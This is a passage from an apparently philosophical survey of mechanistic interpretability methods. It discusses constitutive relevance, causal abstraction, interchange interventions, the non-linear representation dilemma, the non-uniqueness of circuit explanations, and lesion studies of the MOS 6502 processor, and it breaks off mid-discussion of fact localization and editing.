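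According to Mueller, Halpern proves that dependence carries along a chain from A through B to C if A can set B to any of its possible values and every path from A to C goes through B. The boulder fails the second condition because it also threatens the hiker directly. Mueller expects both conditions to fail for most neurons, since many other neurons affect B and many paths bypass it. All the paths do go through the residual stream as a whole, but it is too coarse to explain much. He therefore advises researchers to treat each edge in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it joins, since A may not affect the answer even if A affects B and B affects the answer.

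A search that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the answer can miss what activates an important component. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Samuel Marks and colleagues had studied how the model continues numbered lists, such as by predicting "4" after items 1 to 3. Their circuit included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit fed into that feature.

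Mueller ran the same search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the difference between two logits. This revealed a chain in which first-layer features for particular numbers feed into features for lists of numbers in any order, which feed into features for increasing sequences. A parallel chain starts with commas in general and narrows to commas in lists of numbers. The new circuit also showed that the layer 3 feature responds mainly to numbers, although the earlier work had described it as promoting the next item in ordered lists generally.

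A process theorist would welcome the added steps because they show how the network built up the feature. Mueller found them with ordinary interventions, by changing which effect he measured. But repeating this for every component would soon make a circuit too large to understand. His search also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, perhaps only because the test text contained many citations. He recommends keeping some of these local dependences if the aim is to predict how the model will behave on new inputs. He also recommends using more varied text to exclude features tied to one format.

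## Is a component a cause of the behaviour or a part of it?

Typing "The capital of France is" starts GPT-2 small on the task of naming a capital. The activity of head L9H8 is part of doing that task, as a piston's movement is part of an engine's running. Constitutive relevance is this relation between a mechanism's behaviour and the parts whose activities make it up. It can't be ordinary causation if causes have to be separate from their effects. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) uses the philosopher David Lewis's example that speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause the speaker to speak its first half.

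Salmon had already drawn a similar distinction between two aspects of explanation. The etiological aspect concerns the earlier causes of the thing explained, which for L9H8 would include the training that gave the head its weights. The constitutive aspect concerns what goes on inside the thing explained. A circuit explanation is constitutive, because it lists the components whose activities make up the model's performance of a task. But researchers find circuits by intervening, and Woodward's account of interventions is about causes. So researchers need a further reason to conclude from an ablation that a head is part of the mechanism.

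### Testing from above and from below

Carl Craver proposed such a reason, the mutual manipulability test, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). On this test, a component is constitutively relevant to what a system does if

1. the component is part of the system;
2. some intervention on the component's activity changes what the system does;
3. some intervention on what the system does changes the component's activity.

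*A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle* describes research on spatial memory in rats that shows how the test works. Working from the top down, researchers put rats in a familiar maze and detected activity in the hippocampus as the rats found their way. Working from the bottom up, they inhibited the hippocampus and measured how well the rats could still navigate.

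For an attention head, the bottom-up test is to ablate the head and see whether performance changes, and the top-down test is to give the network the task and see whether the head becomes active. Craver and his critics take their examples mainly from biology, so this application to networks and those below are reconstructions.

Craver uses the bottom-up test to exclude side effects. Blood flow in the brain changes when people do mental tasks, but preventing an increase in flow wouldn't stop them from doing the task, so he concludes that the change isn't part of the mechanism. In the small network with y = 3h + 0k, k is also a side effect. The top-down test helps to exclude background conditions. People can't complete words without a beating heart, but Craver doesn't count the heart as part of the mechanism for completing words. A component that gives the same output on every prompt is similar,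 because setting the task doesn't change it, even though zeroing it may ruin the answer.

The top-down test is weaker in a network than in a rat. An attention head always outputs something, and almost any change to the prompt changes almost every activation, so the result depends on what the researcher compares the task with. If the researcher compares the capitals task with one of the many unrelated tasks that also activate L10H0, the capitals task might seem to make little difference to that head, even though the head helps to produce the answer.

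### Why nobody can intervene on the whole alone

The third condition of Craver's test requires an intervention on the whole system's behaviour. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that no such intervention can meet Woodward's conditions. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Its cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse, and these events make up the folding. Touching the plant is supposed to be the top-down intervention that shows the ion release is part of the folding.

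The folding can't change unless something in the cells changes too. Any touch that changes the folding must therefore also change the cells, and there are three ways this could happen:

- The touch changes the folding, which then changes the cells.
- The touch changes the cells, which then changes the folding.
- The touch changes both, by separate routes.

If the folding changes the cells or the cells change the folding, then a whole and its parts are related as cause and effect, an idea most philosophers of mechanisms reject. If the touch instead changes both by separate routes, it breaks Woodward's rule that an intervention may affect the outcome only through the variable it is meant to change.

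The same problem arises in a simple calculation. Let h = ReLU(2x) and y = 3h, and treat the pair (h, y) as the whole process. Raising x from 1 to 2 changes the pair from (2, 6) to (4, 12). But x doesn't change h by first changing the pair, because h is part of the pair.

The intervention is therefore fat-handed. Someone who damages a plant with a high-pressure hose can avoid the damage by switching to a watering can, but no technique can change a whole while leaving all its parts as they were. Bottom-up interventions don't have this problem, because a part can change without changing the whole.

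Baumgartner and Gebharter read Craver as making mutual manipulability necessary for constitutive relevance. On that reading, no mechanism has any constituents, because nothing can meet the condition. Craver and colleagues reply that he meant the test only as a sufficient condition. Their reply avoids the absurd conclusion, but the test is still of little use to experimenters.

The philosopher Bert Leuridan accepts that constitution is a kind of causation running in both directions between whole and part. This fits a transformer poorly, because each activation in a run depends only on earlier ones, so the equations contain no loops. Woodward has amended his conditions to exempt variables that depend on each other in non-causal ways. But Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that under the amended conditions, wholes and parts that pass Craver's test still count as causes of each other.

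### Between the prompt and the answer

Craver and colleagues respond by redefining top-down interventions. They build on Harinen's *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2014) and Prychitko's *The Causal Situationist Account of Constitutive Relevance* (2019). They describe a mechanism's behaviour as a process with an input and an output, and say that the experimenter intervenes on the input, which comes before the parts and doesn't contain them. For example, tapping a roundworm on the head starts a process that ends with the worm moving backwards.

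Their new criterion, matched interlevel experiments, combines three experiments. The table lists the results that would show that a touch-sensitive neuron is part of the worm's reversing and that L9H8 is part of GPT-2 small's answering "Paris".

| Experiment | Worm | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Give the input and inhibit the part | With the neuron silenced, a tap no longer makes the worm reverse | With L9H8 ablated on the France prompt, the logit of "Paris" falls |
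| Stimulate the part | Current in the neuron makes the worm reverse | Patching L9H8's France activation into the Germany run moves the answer towards "Paris" |
| Give the input and record the part | The neuron fires as the tapped worm reverses | L9H8 copies information about France as the model answers "Paris" |

They add a matching condition, which requires the activity that the experimenter produces or prevents to be of the same kind as the activity she records, and in an overlapping range. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extremely fast firing can kill the neuron, but brushing the worm's head can't. So the two findings together don't show that the neuron's firing links the brushing to the neuron's death.

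A patch from an ordinary run meets this condition because the head had that value on some prompt. Zeroing a head, or steering it with a large vector, may not meet it. The condition applies to one component at a time, though, so it doesn't exclude unnatural combinations of individually ordinary values.

According to Craver and colleagues, the experiments work because they show causal betweenness, meaning that the input affects the part and the part affects the output. They also think that a productive process must connect the input to the part and the part to the output, and they treat successful manipulation as evidence of that process, not as what constitutes it. So they combine an interventionist method with a process account of what it detects. They hope that a suitable theory of production will cover mechanisms that work by inhibition, but they leave that theory for later.

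The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, because it misses some parts. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other takes over, so the concentration of the blood doesn't detectably change. Craver and colleagues still count both kidneys as parts of the mechanism. Components with backups in GPT-2 small would fail the inhibition experiment for the same reason.

### Has constitution become causation?

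Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, think the revision gives up what made constitutive relevance distinctive. The original test checked whether a whole and its part depend on each other. The revised test checks whether the part depends on the input and the output depends on the part, and nobody manipulates the worm's behaviour as a whole. Tapping the worm changes only the input. To change the behaviour itself, an experimenter would have to alter how the worm responds to a tap, for instance by rewiring its brain. For a language model, this would mean changing the weights so that the same prompt gives a different answer.

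They also complain that a merely sufficient condition can't show that anything is *not* a part. This matters for circuits, since a good one should leave out components that don't belong. Wang and colleagues' minimality test partly solves the problem, because it checks whether a head has an effect once some suitable set of other heads is missing. The same test would count both kidneys as parts, since each has an effect when the other is missing.

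Baumgartner and Casini then ask what "causally between" means. If it means only that a causal path runs from the input through the part to the output, the criterion is too demanding. Recording the part and then either inhibiting or stimulating it would be enough to establish such a path, and the matching condition would be unnecessary.

If the criterion is meant to show that an influence can pass along the whole path, it is too weak. Suppose a head tracks the country only in English prompts, while later layers respond to that head only in other languages. Someone who records the head in English but ablates and patches it in other languages could get every result that Craver and colleagues require. Yet information about the country never passes through the head to the answer. Baumgartner and Casini propose keeping the context fixed, blocking the other routes and then varying the input. Interpretability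 researchers can follow much of this advice by using the same prompts for all the experiments and adding path patching.

But using the same prompts doesn't rule out the interpretability illusion. In the example with the numbers u and w, an activation's position along the direction (1, 1) changes with the input, and patching in the "present" or the "absent" position pushes the output in opposite directions. Both positions occur in ordinary runs, which satisfies the matching condition. The direction therefore passes every test, although the part of it that varies with the input isn't the part that affects the output. Craver and colleagues could reply that an arbitrary direction isn't a genuine part in the way a worm's neuron is. They would then need to say which directions are genuine parts, since interpretability researchers often treat directions as components.

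In *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, Şerban (2026) agrees that the revision removes the incoherence in Craver's original test, but argues that it does so by reducing constitution to causal mediation. Experiments on the action potential, the electrical spike that a neuron fires, can meet all the requirements of the revised criterion and still show only that one thing mediates between two others. Şerban also considers whether levels of organisation or some special explanatory value could make constitution distinctive again, and concludes that neither can once constitution is identified with causal betweenness. On this view, mechanistic explanations are powerful because of careful work on complicated causal structures, and there is no separate relation of constitution for them to describe.

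Craver and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They write that constitutive relevance "amounts to a kind of causal mediation" and welcome the connection with causal modelling. They can still say that the head is part of the process from prompt to answer and so doesn't cause it. This is true, but it follows from the head's position between the prompt and the answer, so we need no further experiment to establish it.

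### What patching would have to show

If Craver and colleagues are right, interpretability researchers already test for constitutive relevance. The three experiments they ask for are ablation, patching and recording on the same task, and the indirect effect that Vig and colleagues measured directly estimates how much of the prompt's influence goes through a component. A single successful patch wouldn't meet the full criterion, but a typical circuit study does most of what it requires.

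If their critics are right, the same studies establish only causal relations. Anyone who still holds that constitution is more than causation would need other evidence, which Baumgartner and Casini describe. In their No De-Coupling theory, a phenomenon's constituents belong to a set of its parts such that everything that changes the phenomenon also changes at least one member of the set. The set must contain no superfluous members, and the pattern must hold no matter how many further causes researchers discover. In the mimosa, the evidence would be a long and unsuccessful search for something that changes the folding without affecting the cells, because constitution would explain why the search failed. Şerban and Holm (2020), in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, had earlier argued that this theory fits scientific practice better than mutual manipulability does.

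The theory is hard to apply to a network because the result depends on how we describe the phenomenon. If the phenomenon is just the answer, no set of heads would pass, because a researcher can change the answer by overwriting the residual stream after the last layer, without affecting any head. If the phenomenon is the complete run, including every activation, then changing k in the small network changes the phenomenon by definition, so k counts as a constituent even though it contributes nothing to the output. The theory needs a description of the task between these two, and it is difficult to see how anyone could choose one without already knowing which activations matter.

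Interpretability researchers would lose little by dropping the category of parts when they study activations. Once they know which activations carry the prompt's influence to the answer, and by what routes, they don't seem to be missing a further fact about which ones are parts of the process.

Weights are a harder case because a prompt never changes them, so they can't mediate its effect, but most researchers would say they are part of how the network works. Craver and colleagues discuss a similar case, the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle that turns with the pedals. They count the bracket as a component because the bike won't go without it, even though pedalling doesn't change it. Baumgartner and Casini object that the bracket is not causally between pedalling and moving, and that if standing conditions like this can be components, gravity and the friction of the road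 would seem to qualify too.

This objection has less force for a network, because the program lists the variables on which the output depends, and these include the weights but not the temperature of the data centre. So a researcher can count the weights as parts without counting everything else that keeps the computer running. But the list doesn't help her decide which of GPT-2 small's more than 100 million weights to mention when explaining why it answers "Paris".

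## Can interventions show which algorithm a network runs?

A researcher can know which activations carry a prompt's influence to the answer without knowing what calculation those activations perform. Two networks can give the same answers by different procedures, just as one pupil can multiply on paper while another has memorised the table. To find out which procedure a network uses, interpretability researchers write down a candidate algorithm, make matching changes inside the algorithm and the network, and check whether both still give the same answers.

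### When an algorithm matches a network

Psychologists have given children and chimpanzees a task with two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs consist of identical objects or if neither does, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in the first pair, compares those in the second, and then compares the two results. If 0 and 1 stand for the objects, Geiger and colleagues write this algorithm as a circuit of three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ:

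B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂),  B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄),  C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

A table listing the answer for each of the 16 possible inputs would do the task as well as the circuit. We can tell them apart only by intervening. The circuit contains B₁, which the table lacks, and changing B₁ while keeping the inputs fixed changes the circuit's answer.

Causal abstraction makes this comparison exact. Let L be the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. We need one function, τ, to translate the network's states into the algorithm's, and another, ω, to translate interventions. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention i in the chosen set,

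τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i)

So we must get the same values whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm.

In the simplest version, called constructive abstraction, each variable in the algorithm corresponds to its own group of neurons, and no neuron belongs to two groups. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Abstraction* that every constructive abstraction combines three operations: ignoring some of the network's variables, merging others into groups, and treating different values of a group as the same value.

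### One swap, worked through

The two neurons introduced at the start, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), belong to a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand to match the XNOR circuit. Two more neurons, h₃ and h₄, do the same for x₃ and x₄. Let p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄. With inputs of 0 and 1, p is 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it doesn't, and q does the same for the second pair. The next layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the output is

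y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

The network answers "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if it is above 0. The weights on the last two terms have to be negative for this to work, and the formula for a larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* subtracts the same terms.

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
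| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

We align the two by matching h₁ and h₂ with B₁, and h₃ and h₄ with B₂. We read B₁ as 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, and read B₂ from h₃ and h₄ in the same way. The four neurons in the next layer match nothing in the algorithm, so we ignore them.

In the base input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair is the same and the second is different. The activations h₁ to h₄ are (0, 0, 1, 0), y is 0.01, and the network outputs "no". For the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), h₁ and h₂ are 1 and 0. An interchange intervention copies those two values into the base run, changing the activations to (1, 0, 1, 0). Both p and q are now 1, so y falls to 0 and the output becomes "yes". In the algorithm, the matching swap sets B₁ to 0 while B₂ stays at 0, so C becomes 1, which also means "yes".

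One successful swap is weak evidence, but this network is small enough to test every possible swap. The larger version, which uses three shapes in place of 0 and 1, has 81 inputs, so there are 81³, or 531,441, ways to choose a base and a separate source for each of B₁ and B₂. The code that accompanies *Causal Abstraction* checks that the network and the algorithm agree in every case.

The match covers only values that some input produces, so the abstraction doesn't describe how the network behaves under off-distribution activations. Suppose we set both h₁ and h₂ to 1, which no input does. They are equal, so B₁ is 1 under our rule, meaning "same". But p is now 2, and if the second pair is the same, y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the network outputs "no", as if the first pair were different. In the larger version, Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the translation undefined for such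 states.

### A score and a way to search

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers measure how closely they match with interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the score is ordinary accuracy. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing scores about 50%.

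Finding a good alignment is harder, because training doesn't usually give each variable its own neurons. Suppose a network stores two independent variables, a and b, across two neurons:

n₁ = (a + b)/√2,  n₂ = (a − b)/√2

Suppose a and b are both 0 in the base run, and a is 2 and b is 0 in the source run. Copying n₁ alone then sets both a and b to 1, so neither has its source value. But if we first rotate the axes so that one runs along a and the other along b, we can copy a without changing b, then rotate back and let the network continue.

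Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions each variable should occupy. The method then makes many swaps in the rotated coordinates and uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. It leaves the network's weights unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues recount an early success in which researchers trained a network on the task with two pairs. The researchers couldn't find groups of neurons that matched the two comparisons, but they did find a rotation that revealed them. This was striking because some psychologists had doubted that neural networks could solve this sort of task in a general way. However, the search uses the algorithm's answers as its training target, so a high score could mean either that the rotation uncovered variables the network already used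 or that the search found another way to produce the required answers.

### What if the alignment map can be anything?

A rotation is a very limited kind of alignment map. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit, and any reversible function from activations to new coordinates would do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such limit, the test can't distinguish between algorithms. Any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, provided that:

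1. the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can;
2. different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input;
3. at every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it;
4. the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place;
5. the network gives the right answers on the task.

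All of these are fairly plausible. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with randomly chosen weights almost certainly satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding in real computers. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, though language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

A small circuit from Geiger and colleagues helps explain how such a strong result is possible. It takes the same inputs and gives the same answers as the XNOR circuit, but it has only two internal units. D₁ records whether the first pair of inputs match, and D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂. No unit records whether the second pair match, and changing D₁ does not affect the answer.

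But we can also describe this circuit with two new variables, B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = XNOR(D₁, D₂). On every input, B₂ shows whether the second pair is the same, and the answer is XNOR(B₁, B₂), as in the original algorithm. On the base input (1, 1, 1, 0), D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0. If we set B₁ to 0 and hold B₂ at 0, translating back gives D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1. The answer changes to "yes", as the algorithm requires, because the translation altered D₂, the unit that holds the answer. The final comparison therefore happens in our translation and not in the circuit.

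With an unrestricted map, we could do this for any algorithm. Different inputs produce different activations, so each activation identifies its input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore assign to each activation the values that the algorithm's variables have on that input. After a swap, the map must give an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The full proof must also keep the map reversible and handle several layers. Sutter and colleagues describe the resulting map as a form of extreme overfitting that requires perfect information about the network and its hidden states.

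### Perfect scores in untrained networks

A map might exist but be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They compared maps that use individual neurons, maps that rotate the activations, and non-linear maps made from small reversible neural networks.

The network trained on the task with two pairs had three layers and was over 99% accurate. With rotations, the score for the obvious algorithm fell considerably in the third layer, which seemed to show that the network no longer kept the comparisons separate there. With non-linear maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps even scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

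They also tested Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences like the ones about Mary and John. Their candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names repeat in the same order (A and B, then A gives to B) or in reverse (A and B, then B gives to A). Non-linear maps scored 100% on untrained models of every size. In the largest model, which began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, the most complex map scored nearly 100% throughout training. Rotations scored nearly 100% only once the model was fully trained.

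These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model doesn't choose the right names, so it isn't using the algorithm to choose them. A perfect score here must therefore depend on what the map contributes, though the map relies on information about the names that random weights happen to preserve.

The search failed for a third algorithm for the task with two pairs, which copies the first object into an internal variable and does everything else in a single step. This algorithm scored about 50% with all three types of map, although the theorem guarantees a perfect map if its assumptions hold. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear maps weren't complex enough, since the network's activations did seem to identify the first object. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of finding these maps in practice as a reason to doubt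 that the proof provides good explanations. Their objection is reasonable for this algorithm, but it doesn't apply to the untrained Pythia models, where the search worked perfectly.

### Many explanations for one small network

Requiring a simple map doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to let them list possible explanations and test each one. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

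Even XOR has several algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, checks whether only the second is 1, and returns 1 if either is true. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 different formulas for XOR that use only simple gates and a limited number of steps.

They then looked for explanations in two ways. In the first, they searched for circuits by deleting everything outside each candidate and checking whether what remained still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. For each one, they counted the ways to label its neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' activations. There were 535.8 on average and 45,543 in total.

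In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that matched its variables under interchange interventions. They tried only two of the algorithms and found 159 alignments with a perfect score, including some for both. So neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

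Méloux and colleagues couldn't search a large network this way, but they found a suggestive case in a bigger one. They trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons. The small final part alone contained 3,209 working circuits. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, it can be combined with each of these, so the whole network has at least that many.

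The totals exaggerate how much researchers could disagree. Two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra neuron, and two alignments count as different if they put the same algorithm in different places. The 45,543 interpretations are weaker evidence than the 159 alignments, because an interpretation only has to fit the activations and doesn't have to pass any swap tests. Running a circuit after deleting everything else shows that it *can* compute XOR, but not that it produces the answer in the intact network.

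The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss because they match the network to different algorithms even though each passed the standard interventionist test perfectly, using plain groups of neurons and no elaborate map.

### Does a rock compute?

Philosophers raised a similar problem before language models existed. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four states, s₁ to s₄, while a simple machine alternates between two states, A and B. If we pair s₁ and s₃ with A, and s₂ and s₄ with B, the rock's history matches the machine's, so the rock seems to be running the machine's program. Hilary Putnam and John Searle gave famous versions of this triviality argument. If the argument is sound, nearly everything runs a given program.

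But the pairing covers only what the rock actually did, not what would have happened if it had been in a different state. David Chalmers also required that the computation's state have several parts, that each part correspond to its own part of the physical system, and that the causal relations among them match. Causal abstraction develops the same idea more precisely, and a rock that merely warms up would fail its tests.

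Geiger and colleagues recognise the theorem about unrestricted maps as an even stronger triviality argument, because its maps satisfy causal and counterfactual requirements that the rock doesn't. Its conclusion is more modest than Putnam's in one respect, though, because it covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network. It therefore doesn't imply that a network trained to compare shapes is also playing chess. It does threaten the further claim that the network reaches its answers by one of these algorithms *and not another*, which researchers use causal abstraction to test.

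### Restricting the map

The simplest remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. Many interpretability researchers already do this because they hypothesize that networks store concepts along directions in activation space. Under this restriction, the theorem no longer applies, and the untrained Pythia models would not have received perfect scores. A plausible reason for the restriction is that a later layer begins by multiplying and adding activations, so it can easily read information stored along a direction.

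The linear hypothesis isn't always true. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that a vector's direction stored a symbol's identity and its length stored the symbol's position. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no comparable case in a large pretrained language model. But *Causal Abstraction* warns against building the linear hypothesis into the theory, because that could rule out real structure. It proposes treating each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test.

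This is hard to test. If we allow only linear maps, we can't find variables that a network stores non-linearly, but if we allow complex maps, we may find variables that the map itself created. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and compare it with the earlier debate about probes that merely memorise. In that debate, researchers proposed several ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never agreed on one.

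The experiments give some support to linear maps, whose scores rose roughly in step with the Pythia model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this evidence suggestive but admit that they can't turn it into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. And the subspace illusion arises even with a single direction, so restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't prevent it.

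### Testing the map on new inputs

A map that works by looking up inputs should fail on inputs it has never seen. Sutter and colleagues tested this with the sentences about two people, training the map on one set of names and evaluating it on a completely different set. The score was low, so the map had evidently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read their order.

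Geiger and colleagues argue that this is what we should want from an explanation anyway. Suppose a child does well on the two-pair task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If she compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed when we replace the faces with arrows pointing up or down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. An explanation that only fits the original shapes and faces would not let us predict this. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two amounts might receive the price in a different currency.

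This requirement is more convincing than banning all complex maps, because it tests each map's predictions. However, the result depends on how new the inputs are. The non-linear maps did well on fresh examples of the same kind and failed only when the names changed as well. A researcher who holds back a random set of sentences for testing, as is usual in machine learning, could miss this failure.

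New inputs can't settle every case, either. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, apart from the small amount of noise that Méloux and colleagues added to some of them. If an alignment gets every swap right on all four, there are no other combinations to test it on. If several alignments pass, anyone who wants a single explanation needs another reason to prefer one. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that we should reject an algorithm just because it uses one more neuron. They suggest further requirements, such as a causal justification for every component that an explanation leaves out.

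### Accepting several explanations

Another response is to drop the requirement that only one algorithm explain a network. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics. The two start from different quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Similarly, a researcher may not need to choose between two algorithms if both help her predict and control a network.

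This fits the interventionist account well, because the account does not imply that only one set of variables can answer what-if questions correctly. Geiger and colleagues even suggest reading the theorem positively, because its proof shows how to control any suitable network in terms of the algorithm's variables. They conclude that it is hard to see what more we could demand if we want to explain only one precisely defined set of answers.

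But this control may tell us little, as the circuit with D₁ and D₂ shows. We can "set B₁" in that circuit only by working out what the answer should be and writing it into D₂. Since we can already write any answer into D₂, being able to write this one teaches us nothing about the circuit. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge the intuition that the circuit doesn't really run the XNOR algorithm, but they attribute the intuition's force to our interest in predicting new cases.

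A process theorist could explain the intuition differently, though this is again a reconstruction. In an ordinary run of that circuit, no unit takes the value "the second pair is the same" and passes it to a final comparison, so the XNOR algorithm describes a step that never happens. This objection works because we accept D₁ and D₂ as the circuit's real parts. In a trained network, where variables may be spread over many neurons, the process theorist would first have to say which coordinates are real, and so would face the same choice of map as everyone else.

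### How many swaps are enough?

Even with a fixed map and a fixed algorithm, researchers usually test only a sample of the possible swaps. If 1 in 100 swaps fails, there is still about a 5% chance that 300 swaps chosen at random will all succeed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) applies statistical theory to this problem. If a researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, then with 95% confidence the true score is within

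√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the measured one. For 1,000 swaps, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, and reducing it to one point takes about 18,400 swaps.

That formula doesn't apply if she keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good, because a lucky streak could then decide the result. A simple correction that allows for checking after every swap widens the margin at 1,000 swaps to 9.5 points. The paper also describes a method that accounts for how much the results actually vary. In the paper's experiments, this method needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests.

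The score also depends on which swaps the researcher includes. One of the paper's experiments used a simplified version of a network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping only the 256 of 512 neurons in one layer whose activations varied most. The test compared the two networks after swapping the activations of a random selection of those 256 neurons between images. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the networks agreed 99% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify a score of at least 90%. When each had a 50% chance, they agreed only 69% of the time. A claim that the simplified network "matches" the original is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of swap.

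We can be certain of a score without knowing which mechanism produced it. On the sentences about Mary and John, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* measured how much of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name returned when it restored different sets of heads. It certified a recovery of at least 95% for a set of three heads after 840 runs and for a set of 13 after 357. The paper explicitly limits itself to estimating a score and doesn't address whether the proposed abstraction captures the right causal structure. More swaps of the same kind in an untrained Pythia model would only make us more confident that its score is close to 100%.

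## What must be added to a causal claim to make it an explanation?

A researcher can run a causal experiment correctly, describe the result accurately and still not understand how the system works. This is easiest to see in a machine that engineers already understand, such as the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to this processor and asked whether the results would lead to the explanation that engineering students learn.

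### Transistors that stop Donkey Kong

Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors in enough detail for a simulation to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then started each game and checked whether the chip drew the first frame.

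| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, as someone used to studying brain damage might, that the 186 transistors in the third row include some Donkey Kong transistors. Transistors carry out simple functions that any program may use, such as part of an addition. Suppose a fault keeps an adder's carry at 0. Then 0 + 0 and 1 + 0 still come out right, but 1 + 1 gives 0 instead of 10, which is 2 in binary. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that adds 1 and 1 while starting, only Donkey Kong fails. A fourth game might fail too, and a small change to Donkey Kong's opening instructions might let it start.

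The causal claim is still true, since forcing that transistor on does stop Donkey Kong from starting, and researchers can repeat the test exactly in the simulation. But they learn almost nothing from it about how the chip works. Engineers hardly mention individual transistors when they explain that. They say the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers and saving the result.

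Jonas and Kording made the test harder than it had to be. They simulated only the start of each game, and they admit that the results would have been more meaningful if they had controlled the program, for instance by making the chip repeat the same sum. But a researcher has to suspect that the chip contains an adder before thinking to test it with sums.

### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

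Experiments on language models have produced a similar puzzle. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the layers where restoring an activation makes the model output a fact it had stopped producing, and then edited the weights in those layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested, one fact at a time, whether a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, as seems natural to expect.

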